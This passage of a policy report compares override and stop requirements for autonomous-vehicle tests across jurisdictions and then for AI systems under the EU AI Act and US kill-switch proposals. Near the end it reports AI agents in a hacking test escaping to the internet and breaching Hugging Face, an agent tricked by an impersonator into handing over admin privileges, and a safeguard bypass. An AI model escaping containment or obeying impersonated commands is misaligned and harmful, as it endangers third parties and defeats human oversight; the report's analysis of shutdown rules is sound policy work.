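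That omission matters because the rules describe a remote assistant as helping when the vehicle "encounters a situation it cannot manage". A car that has misread a situation may not detect that it needs help. If it then drives towards a hazard, an assistant waiting for a request will have no reason to press stop. A safety driver watching the road is much more likely to catch this kind of failure.

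The two jobs also have different requirements. Remote drivers need a state permit, three years with a licence and roughly the same clean record as safety drivers, and their employers must assess the risk of fatigue. Remote assistants need a valid licence and training for each type of request they handle. This lighter standard is reasonable for someone giving advice, but less reasonable for someone deciding whether to stop a car in traffic.

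#### First responders and emergency zones

California has also given police and firefighters some control over driverless vehicles. From July 2026, manufacturers of vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds must certify that remote staff answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. Officials near a vehicle must be able to reach those staff just as quickly through a voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

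California's autonomous vehicle rules, and the statute behind them, require access to a manual override system only if the vehicle is "equipped with" one. Police and firefighters must then be able to use it to immobilise or move the vehicle, and the manufacturer must train them. The California DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements, which could give the impression that every vehicle must have one.

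The manufacturer of a test vehicle without an override system must still publish a plan that explains how to switch off the autonomous mode, check that it is off and disconnect the electrical power. An officer should then be able to disable any driverless test car, even if nobody at the scene can drive it away. This is useful when a stopped car is blocking the entrance to a fire station, but it does little to prevent a moving car from hitting a pedestrian.

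Officials can also order vehicles out of an emergency zone by sending the manufacturer an emergency geofencing message, which gives the zone's location. The manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to the DMV's announcement, vehicles already inside must leave and no others may enter. But the rule sets a deadline only for sending the direction, so a company could meet the deadline while one of its cars was still stuck inside. The DMV changed its definition of the zone to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further.

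Unlike a safety driver, who can brake one car, a public official using this kind of override decides where a whole fleet may go without controlling any single vehicle. The override is also much slower than a brake pedal. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 335 metres in 30 seconds and 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. These provisions can deal with obstruction and keep cars away from a fire, but they cannot prevent an imminent collision.

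#### What companies report about takeovers

Under the previous rules, companies reported every deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary takeovers by test drivers. They now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a failure that prevented the system from driving reliably. The DMV explained that the old reports provided no "meaningful safety insights".

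The old totals were hard to interpret because a cautious company would report more takeovers than a careless one with the same software. But a regulator comparing the harm an override prevents with the harm it causes needs to know how many takeovers were needless, and the new reports omit most of those. It would have been better to keep both categories and report them separately.

The 2026 rules also opened California's roads to heavy self-driving trucks, which must meet some separate requirements. Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules do not change the state Public Utilities Commission's own requirements for robotaxi companies.

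### Nevada and the states that require nobody aboard

Nevada's first regulations took effect in March 2012. Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) required anyone operating a vehicle in autonomous mode to have a special endorsement on their driver's licence. The next year, the state put its rule for test operators into statute. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Testing autonomous vehicle* (2015) requires a human operator to monitor the vehicle and be able to take immediate manual control if the technology fails or another emergency arises.

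Nevada's wording is nearly identical to California's, except that California specified the driver's seat, while Nevada lets the operator sit anywhere that allows immediate manual control. Nevada's version therefore accommodates unusual vehicles more easily.

In 2017 Nevada extended the rule from testing to all operation but removed the explicit duty to monitor the vehicle. The amended Nevada Revised Statutes still require the operator to be able to take over immediately. Someone who isn't watching the road could hardly do that in many emergencies, so the law may still imply a duty to monitor, but an inspector could enforce an explicit duty more easily.

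The same amendment let companies test or operate a fully autonomous vehicle with nobody aboard, subject to a condition elsewhere in the chapter. Vehicles that are not fully autonomous must have a means of engaging and disengaging the automation, according to Nevada Revised Statutes' *Requirements for testing or operating vehicle upon highways in this State* (2019). Nevada thus requires both a device and a person for vehicles designed to need a driver, but does not require a person for vehicles designed to operate without one. This is convenient for manufacturers, but it ties the rule to the vehicle's design, and a Level 4 prototype on its first day of testing may need a safety driver more than a well-tested Level 3 car does.

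Texas, Arizona and Michigan already allowed self-driving freight deliveries without a safety driver in the vehicle, Trucking Dive reported in its coverage of California's new rules. Companies in these states may still choose to have someone aboard, as Tesla did when it tested its Cybercab in Austin.

### Whether strict rules have meant fewer crashes

A simple comparison of crash rates in strict and permissive states would be a misleading measure of these laws' effects, because companies choose where to test. If strict rules lead companies to test their least mature systems elsewhere, permissive states will have higher crash rates even if their rules have no effect on how any given car performs. The bias could also run the other way if companies send their best vehicles to states where they can remove the driver.

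A comparison of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas with Waymo's cars in California would reflect differences in software, sensors and operating practices as well as in law. Roads, weather, speeds and reporting also vary between states, and a state that does not collect mileage cannot calculate a crash rate. There is little to compare yet for heavy trucks, because California prohibited autonomous ones until April 2026.

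Serious crashes are also so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect. Suppose test cars have one serious crash per million miles in a permissive state and half as many in a strict one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 68 crashes in total, which would take roughly 45 million miles of driving in each state. Waymo's supervised cars covered less than a seventh of that distance around Phoenix in 2019.

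Comparing the same company's software on similar roads with and without a safety driver would be more informative. The comparison would still have to correct for timing, since companies usually remove the driver after the software has improved. A regulator could make such studies possible by requiring companies to report mileage by software version and by whether a safety driver was aboard. California already collects the software version of each test vehicle when a company applies for a permit.

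### The wording compared

The table covers the District of Columbia, California and Nevada. Their rules differ most clearly in how they word the override. "None named" means the testing provisions don't mention a particular device, though the person's duties may imply one.

| Rule | Device required | Person required | Time allowed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C., 2013 | Manual override feature | Licensed driver in the control seat | "At any moment" |
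| D.C., with a testing permit (not yet available) | None named | Operator aboard or remote operator | None stated |
| D.C., current rule | None named | Operator aboard; DDOT says behind the wheel | None stated, but must be prepared to take over |
| California, 2012 statute and 2014 rules | None named | Test driver in the driver's seat | "Immediate" control |
| California, Contra Costa pilot | Communication link | Remote operator, with no required power to stop the car | None stated |
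| California, driverless tests under the 2022 rules | Communication link | Remote operator; ability to drive or stop the car optional | None stated |
| California, 2026, with a driver | Driving position with working controls | Test driver in that position | "Immediately" |
| California, 2026, driverless | Communication link and a means of stopping remotely | Remote staff | 30 seconds to answer first responders; none stated for a stop |
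| Nevada, 2013 | None named | Operator seated within reach of control | "Immediate" control |
| Nevada since 2017, not fully autonomous | Means to engage and disengage the automation | Operator seated within reach of control | "Immediate" control |
| Nevada since 2017, fully autonomous | None named | Nobody aboard | None stated |

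## What other countries have required of test vehicles

Nevada dropped its requirement for a human driver by amending its own statute, but many other governments also had to consider the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds Britain and Germany, among others, but not the United States, China or Japan. The Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Its parties have since amended it twice to allow for automation, and the first amendment relied partly on the driver's ability to override the system.

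### The Vienna Convention

Under Article 8(5bis), in force since March 2016, an automated system satisfies the duty of control if it meets the UN's technical rules for vehicles or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Prototypes often contain technology that no UN rule covers yet, so test vehicles mostly had to rely on the override. On a literal reading, an off switch is enough, which is less than California required in 2014, when a test driver had to be able to take physical control. But the amendment kept the separate requirement that a vehicle have a driver.

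Article 34bis of the 1968 Convention addresses the requirement that a vehicle have a driver. It treats a vehicle as having one "while the vehicle is using an automated driving system" that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on how such vehicles operate (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021). The UK government (2021), which had not accepted the amendment at the time, described this to Parliament as "deeming" the requirement satisfied. The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*).

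Article 34bis doesn't mention an override. A country can keep an override requirement, change its form or drop it, but it has to legislate, because the exemption from needing a driver depends on domestic law. The exemption applies only within that country, so a car that lawfully runs without a driver there can't do so in another country unless that country's rules also allow it.

The word "while" in the treaty's exemption complicates the design of an override. If a remote employee switches the system off in a moving car and nobody takes over the steering, the car has no driver and, on a literal reading of the treaty, no exemption until it stops. A command to park avoids this problem because the system keeps driving until the car stops. Overrides that work through the system's own software therefore fit the treaty better, but they are the least independent kind.

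### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two sets of rules with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation, now numbered 185, binds the countries that apply it, a group likely to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation, number 26, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides for itself whether to put it into domestic law.

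Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had reported that the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month.

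Both sets of rules cover the approval of vehicles for general use, so they don't specify who must sit in a prototype. They matter to testing because they describe the vehicle a test programme is supposed to produce, which need not have a traditional override. The manufacturer must instead show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, which the authorities examine. The World Forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly so they could apply to vehicles without driving controls.

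#### A request to take over

An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 from 2021, gave drivers much more power to override. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane. It originally allowed them only in passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Even under those restrictions, the driver could override the system at any time, according to the text carried by the legal database Lexploria.

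The draft of the new rules nearly reversed this. It required manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, for which Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. In such a car, the startled passenger Google's designers had in mind could not take over the driving.

The user can still ask the system to hand over control, but it is unclear what the system must then do. GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises the working papers behind vehicle regulations, lists amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in September and October 2026. According to one paper, readers could misinterpret the current text as obliging the system to begin deactivating whenever the user asks. For systems that need no human backup, the sponsors would allow a handover to begin only if the system determines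 that the user is available to drive.

The handover would then work roughly as follows:

- The system gives a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and suspends any entertainment that the car allows only during automated driving.
- It checks that the user is suitably engaged. The user must be in a position to work the controls, look at the relevant parts of the scene and respond appropriately to the handover.
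- It keeps the car under safe control and gradually reduces its own input as the user takes over. If the car starts to respond unsafely, the system can increase its input again or take back full control.
- If the user is still not engaged when the time runs out, the system cancels the handover. It then brings the car to a safe state or, if the user had started the process, it may simply go back to driving as before.

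None of these amendments is law. They would make good sense for a commuter who has been watching a film at 70 mph, but a regulator shouldn't copy the handover procedure into a testing permit. An override has to work whatever the system is doing, and under this procedure the system decides whether the person may have control. A safety driver often needs control because the system has misjudged something, and a prototype that can misread a cyclist can presumably also misread its driver's face.

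The definition of a safe state is also not fully settled. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that a system that leaves its intended operating conditions must aim to stop somewhere safe, whether or not it has a human backup. Canada proposed listing the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as possible stopping places. A person who triggers a stop under the UN rules might therefore still leave the car in live traffic, as in California.

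#### People outside the vehicle

The UN rules have even less to offer on remote overrides. A May 2026 list of future work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, put remote assistance among the subjects that the original versions did not address. In October, Britain proposed agreed terms for four kinds of remote support:

| Kind of support | What the person outside does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving features until someone lifts the order |
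| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicle without driving it |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the system keeps driving |
| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle |

Remote termination is the closest of these to a stop button, but it keeps a feature off until somebody has decided that the feature is safe to use again. This suits a fault that may affect every car with the same software. In California, by contrast, a remote assistant who stops one car can let it carry on a minute later.

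Britain suggested starting with only definitions. New requirements might follow, including rules on what a vehicle must do when it expects remote support and gets none. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. Until then, a country that wants to require a remote override, or to regulate what happens when a connection drops, will have to write its own rules.

### Britain

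Britain lets companies test automated vehicles without a permit, provided somebody can take control. The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) allows companies to test any level of automation on any UK road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and has a driver "ready, able, and willing to resume control". The driver can be inside or outside the vehicle.

The UK government did not always mention that a test driver could be outside the vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Pathway to Driverless Cars* reported a conclusion from early 2015 that testing was legal "providing a test driver is present and takes responsibility" for safe operation. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that people took the 2015 code to require a driver inside the vehicle, although it didn't quite say so. The 2019 code acknowledged that the driver might be elsewhere and added a section on remote control. AITPM,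 an Australian transport association, reported on the 2019 code under the misleading headline *No need for safety drivers in AVs, says UK government*. The code still required a trained and licensed person to supervise the vehicle at all times, and a person outside had to have the means to resume control.

Britain's remote supervisor has a more demanding role than California's remote assistant, who can stop a car but not steer it. The British supervisor must watch both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and must be able to take over even if the system has not requested help, which covers failures the system doesn't detect. The 2023 code also requires a full view of the road ahead and recommends that companies consider using more than one safety driver or operator.

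Because no permit is required, no official approves the override before the trial. The company is expected to write a safety case, including evidence that the trial is safe with the kind of supervisor it has chosen, and to publish a shortened version. If the supervisor is a remote operator, the safety case would have to explain what the vehicle does when the connection drops. Ignoring the code is not an offence in itself, but it may count against the company in court.

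The government revised the code on 24 June 2026, the same day the World Forum adopted its rules. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the page that carries the code, says the changes simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers.

#### The pilots without a safety driver

Burges Salmon's *The new GB self driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service* describes Britain's new pilot scheme as the first lawful way to operate self-driving vehicles there without a safety driver. The operator must get approval for the vehicle type or a special order for the vehicle, and have the vehicle registered as self-driving under a 2018 Act. To carry passengers, it also needs a permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

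Britain requires no permission to test a vehicle that a person can override, but two or three permissions if nobody can. Regulators elsewhere could copy this arrangement because it gives companies a reason to keep the safety driver until they have enough evidence to show officials.

The 2024 Act defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car with an attentive safety driver therefore doesn't meet the definition, however good its software is.

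According to Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the selfdriving pilot scheme* (2026), the Act should come fully into force from late 2027, with the part on passenger permits brought forward for the pilots. The transport minister Simon Lightwood announced the regulations for those permits on 23 April in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). They were due to take effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. The regulations let the authorities tell emergency crews where to isolate a vehicle's power, and during the pilot period any safety driver on a passenger service must hold a taxi or private hire licence. Holding that licence is some evidence that a person is fit to carry the public, but little evidence that they can catch a software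 failure in time.

The UK government treats trials and its pilot scheme as separate routes. *Interacting with self driving vehicles*, its guidance for first responders, covers only pilot scheme vehicles that have no safety driver. Trials still need a driver, inside or outside the vehicle, who can resume control.

### Germany

Germany's law on the everyday operation of driverless vehicles requires a remote override. The Road Traffic Act first covered automation in 2017, when it required that the driver be able to override the system by hand or deactivate it at any time. A 2021 amendment allowed vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas, provided each has a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres that the system proposes when it gets stuck.

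The supervisor doesn't need a steering wheel or a brake pedal. After deactivation, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. It must do the same if its radio link to the supervisor drops or if somebody gains unauthorised access to that link. This is an unusually clear rule for a lost connection, and a workable one, since a supervisor who has lost the link can't stop the vehicle.

The German override's weak point is that it depends on the vehicle's own equipment to carry out the stop, much like the pull-over button in Google's prototype. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. This protects bystanders from a supervisor who has misjudged the scene on a video feed, but it also means the software can overrule the supervisor on everything except stopping.

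Under the Act, the system must be able to drive without permanent supervision and must alert the supervisor when it needs a decision, so the supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time either. Like California's remote assistants, a German supervisor may learn of a problem only if the vehicle detects it.

In Germany, vehicles still in development need a separate testing permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. Someone must monitor the test vehicle at all times, and if it is designed to run without a driver, the technical supervisor must be on site. Germany relaxes both requirements when a vehicle moves from testing to operation, a distinction that Nevada's rule doesn't make.

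### Japan

Japan's National Police Agency issued guidelines for road tests in 2016 that expected someone to be in the driver's seat, ready to take over. In 2017 the agency published criteria for testing with a remote operator, who had the duties of a driver. These tests required a road-use permit from the police. If the connection delay exceeded what the test plan allowed, the vehicle had to stop safely by itself.

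Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has also allowed Level 4 services with no driver. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. This supervisor does not have to be able to drive the vehicle, and so has much less control than the remote operator in the 2017 criteria.

Japan requires the supervisor to make sure that the monitoring equipment works and to end the automated operation immediately if it doesn't, even if the car is driving perfectly. An inspector can easily check compliance afterwards by comparing when the equipment failed with when the vehicle stopped. But if the same fault has cut off the stop command, the supervisor can't stop the vehicle, and it has to act on its own. A regulator copying the Japanese rule would do well to add the German one.

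### China

China's national testing rules come closest to the "manual override feature" that the District of Columbia once required. Three ministries issued them in 2018 and revised them in 2021. A test vehicle must have both manual and automated modes and allow an instant switch to manual operation in any circumstances. This requirement covers the device as well as the person, and a car with no driving controls can hardly satisfy it.

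Chinese cities run the tests, however, and some allow much more than the national rules do. Shenzhen used its special legislative powers to pass a regulation that took effect in August 2022. It requires a manual mode and a driver for vehicles with conditional or high automation, but lets fully autonomous vehicles operate without either, only in areas and on roads that the city has designated. Beijing moved more gradually in its test zone. Its permits first let safety staff sit in the front passenger seat instead of the driver's seat, then in the back, and later let them leave the car.

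A person in the back seat cannot reach the wheel or pedals, so any override at that stage has to be a stop control or a person elsewhere. Beijing was therefore changing the kind of override with each step, as well as the person's distance from the road.

The central government is now developing rules for finished vehicles. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is speeding up mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which will add more detailed requirements to those in the UN regulation. China led the drafting of that regulation's core contents, so its own standards may well take the same approach to manual control.

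### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea has issued temporary operation permits for test vehicles since 2016. The original conditions required a device that let the driver switch off the automated driving at any time, and another that detected faults and warned the driver. California did not require the second device in test cars in 2014. South Korea later opened the permits to vehicles without a driver's seat and to driverless tests, and in 2024 it granted the start-up RideFlux a permit to work towards running a car with nobody in it.

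Singapore leaves more to the regulator's discretion. Under its 2017 rules on autonomous vehicles, the Land Transport Authority authorises each trial and can attach its own conditions. Companies have generally started with a safety driver aboard, and the Authority can decide trial by trial when that should change. In a small country with one road authority, this is a quick way to adjust a requirement as evidence comes in. The drawback is that other companies and the public can't work out the general rule from the conditions set for one company.

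### Driver, supervisor or safety case

Most of these countries first required an override that a driver in the car could operate, and China's national rules still do. This kind is the easiest to inspect because an official can sit in the car, switch to manual and see whether the steering responds, without understanding the software. The driver may still fail to react in time, but the override doesn't depend on a radio link or on the automated system releasing control.

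Germany and Japan have given the override to a remote supervisor for vehicles in driverless service. An official now has to examine the car, the connection, the number of staff, what they can see and what the vehicle does when it loses contact with them. The word "supervisor" also covers very different powers. A British remote operator must be able to resume control of a test vehicle, a German supervisor can deactivate a vehicle that then parks itself, and a Japanese supervisor must end the trip if the monitoring fails. A rule that requires "remote supervision" without listing the commands that must work could produce any of these arrangements.

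The UN rules and Britain's pilots don't require a particular form of override. The manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle is safe, and may include an override in that argument. This leaves room for vehicles that legislatures haven't anticipated, but it relies on the authority to judge the argument well, and there are already signs that this is difficult. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has asked for a discussion of systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, because engineers have difficulty seeing how such a model reaches a decision or reproducing what it did before an accident. A manufacturer that can't explain its system will struggle to make a convincing argument that it is safe.

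A safety case is also hardest to write at the start of testing, when the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet. Britain's trial code addresses this by requiring both a safety case and a person who can take control, so the public still has some protection if the safety case is wrong. Germany's testing permit has a similar effect, since it requires the technical supervisor to stay on site while the developer is still learning what the vehicle can do.

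## Stop requirements for AI systems other than vehicles

Most rules on test vehicles apply once a car leaves the private track and begins to put the public at risk. Software has no equivalent point, because a company can train a model, test it on its own staff and release it to millions of people without moving it out of the data centre. Lawmakers who want a way to stop an AI system therefore have to decide when the duty to provide one begins, and most have chosen the moment the system goes into use. The EU sets conditions for some tests on real people, but they do not clearly include a stop button. California's SB 1047 would have required a means of shutdown much earlier, but the governor vetoed it.

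### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that the people overseeing them can interrupt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state.

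This duty, in Article 14(4)(e), applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act does not define a safe state. A program that ranks job applicants can stop, and the applicants wait for a person to read their forms, but one that balances pressure in a water network may do damage if it stops without handing over control. The provider has to work out what a safe state is in each case.

Article 14 also concerns oversight while a system is in use. A deployer, the Act's term for an organisation using a system, must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But as Perez points out, no public authority can press the stop button. Authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and may give the provider up to 15 working days to comply.

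The stop-button duty has not started to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Road vehicles fall almost entirely outside the duty because the Act leaves them to EU vehicle law.

### Testing on real people

Article 2(8) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A company can therefore test a hiring program on invented applicants without following the Act, but it must follow the Act when it tests the program on real applicants.

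Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world tests that a provider runs outside a regulatory sandbox (a trial supervised by an authority). The provider must get its test plan approved by the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The approval is effectively a testing permit, and the 30-day deadline, like the District of Columbia's 10-day one, gives officials little time to judge an unfamiliar system.

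Three of the other conditions do some of the work of an override:

- Qualified people with the necessary training and authority must oversee the test.
- Somebody must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so.

The people taking part must normally give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. They can therefore end the test for themselves, unlike a cyclist beside a test car. But the Act defines these subjects as people who participate in the test, so bystanders do not have this right.

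Article 60 doesn't mention a stop button, but it does require that the system's decisions can be reversed. A system in a real-world test probably doesn't have to satisfy Article 14 in full, since one stated purpose of such a test is to find out whether the system conforms to the Act. For many high-risk systems, reversibility is a good substitute for a stop button. A safety driver has to be quick only because nobody can undo a collision, but if a program wrongly rejects a loan application, a bank employee can overturn the decision the next morning.

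The reversibility condition works less well for systems that act. The Act's definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, but the condition leaves out content. On a literal reading, a provider could test a program that sends messages to strangers, even though a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the system to briefly delay each irreversible action. Perez proposes such delays for agents in general. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a deleted file would stay recoverable, and a message would wait for release.

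The exemption for laboratory tests may also cover tests that escape the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A company running the same test in Europe on an unreleased model could probably have relied on Article 2(8), because it intended to keep the agents in an isolated environment. In that case, the conditions in Article 60 would not have applied, even though the people at Hugging Face had not consented to the test.

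### The American proposals

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. This duty would have begun much earlier than California's requirement for controls in Google's prototype car, which applied only when the car reached a public road. A reason for the earlier duty was that a model that can use tools may do harm while its developer is still training it.

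According to Perez, a full shutdown meant stopping any training still under way, as well as the model itself and any modified versions that the developer still controlled. It did not have to cover copies outside the developer's control, such as those other people make of a published model. The bill also required developers to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too.

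Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair criticism of the bill's thresholds, because a small model that controls a chemical plant may need a stop more than a large one that writes essays. It is a weak objection to the shutdown requirement itself. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents but gives nobody the power to interrupt a model.

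In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

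The bill describes the stop in more detail than SB 1047 does. A developer would have to be able to stop a model producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut the whole system down. When a stop is ordered, the developer would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help investigators. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the company could go to court.

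But the Secretary could act only after a defined incident had occurred, which would be too late to prevent the first accident. The stop that the bill requires developers to maintain would help during a test if the developer chose to use it. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching the system back on.

#### California returns to the idea

On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom signed an order that was meant to speed up the state's oversight of AI, pursue independent audits and advance a proposed emergency stop, according to Cirrone (2026) in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had rejected.

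The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models at every stage of training, development and deployment.

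Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down. A demonstration is better evidence than a written protocol. California would have something close to an override requirement for AI models if the legislature required the demonstration before training or internal testing. If it were required only before release, a company could run a test like OpenAI's without having shown that it could stop the test.

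None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

#### Congress in late 2026

Three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says the bill would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models and, according to Bureau of AI, penalise companies for near misses.

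As described so far, these powers allow a model to be stopped but do not require anyone to show before a test that stopping it is possible. Evaluators inside a company could narrow that gap because they could at least see whether a shutdown worked. Near-miss reports would also record some of the successful stops that incident databases tend to miss.

### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

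Perez looked for stop provisions in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, leaving out vehicle codes. Seven contained a binding requirement, and only three of those applied to systems in operation.

The proportion should be read with care, because thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international instruments, technical standards and company frameworks, most of which could not bind anyone. Seven of the remaining fifteen, which are national and regional instruments, have a binding stop of some kind. Few of the seven reach a running system, which is more telling than the proportion. Four act on a service or its use. For example, a California law on labelling AI content applies when a provider learns that a customer has modified the system so that it can no longer carry the label. The provider must revoke that customer's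 licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The three laws that apply to a running AI system are the EU AI Act, South Korea's law on "intelligent informatization" and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

A South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt such a shutdown, so an agency could make a binding request for a company to use a function it was never required to build. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how the shutdown might work.

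Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires more people to act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 or 18 months to comply, depending on the sector, but during that time the authorities can stop one that merely poses a risk of serious harm. The authorities can therefore step in earlier with older systems than with new ones, which seems the wrong way round if regulators know least about the new ones.

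Neither the Korean nor the Vietnamese provision makes a working stop a condition of testing. Both apply to developers, so they could cover a system being tested, but only once people were in danger or an incident had happened.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a law on stopping AI has to settle four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in that judgment. When a vehicle has a safety driver, that one person largely settles all four, but with a large AI model, different organisations may each hold part of the answer.

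A company may be able to stop an AI system but dispute whether it should have to, as happened in June 2026. The U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. But it disputed whether the evidence justified a stop, and it wanted any such power to rest on a clear statutory process. The government disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after it had trained a filter to block the method.

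A stop command for an AI agent needs some check on who is sending it, and that check has to run outside the agent. Letting anyone press an escalator's stop button is safe enough because the button only stops the escalator. But Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

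Many laws let the regulated company judge whether it has met the threshold for stopping. In the EU, deployers must suspend a system if using it as instructed may create a risk, but the provider writes the instructions and usually knows far more about how the system fails. The provider's knowledge also tends to matter most. A member of the public who sees a problem can complain to an EU authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Yet in the July incident, Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A testing condition could require the company to give outsiders a phone number and answer their calls, as California now requires of driverless car companies.

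### Objections to a kill switch

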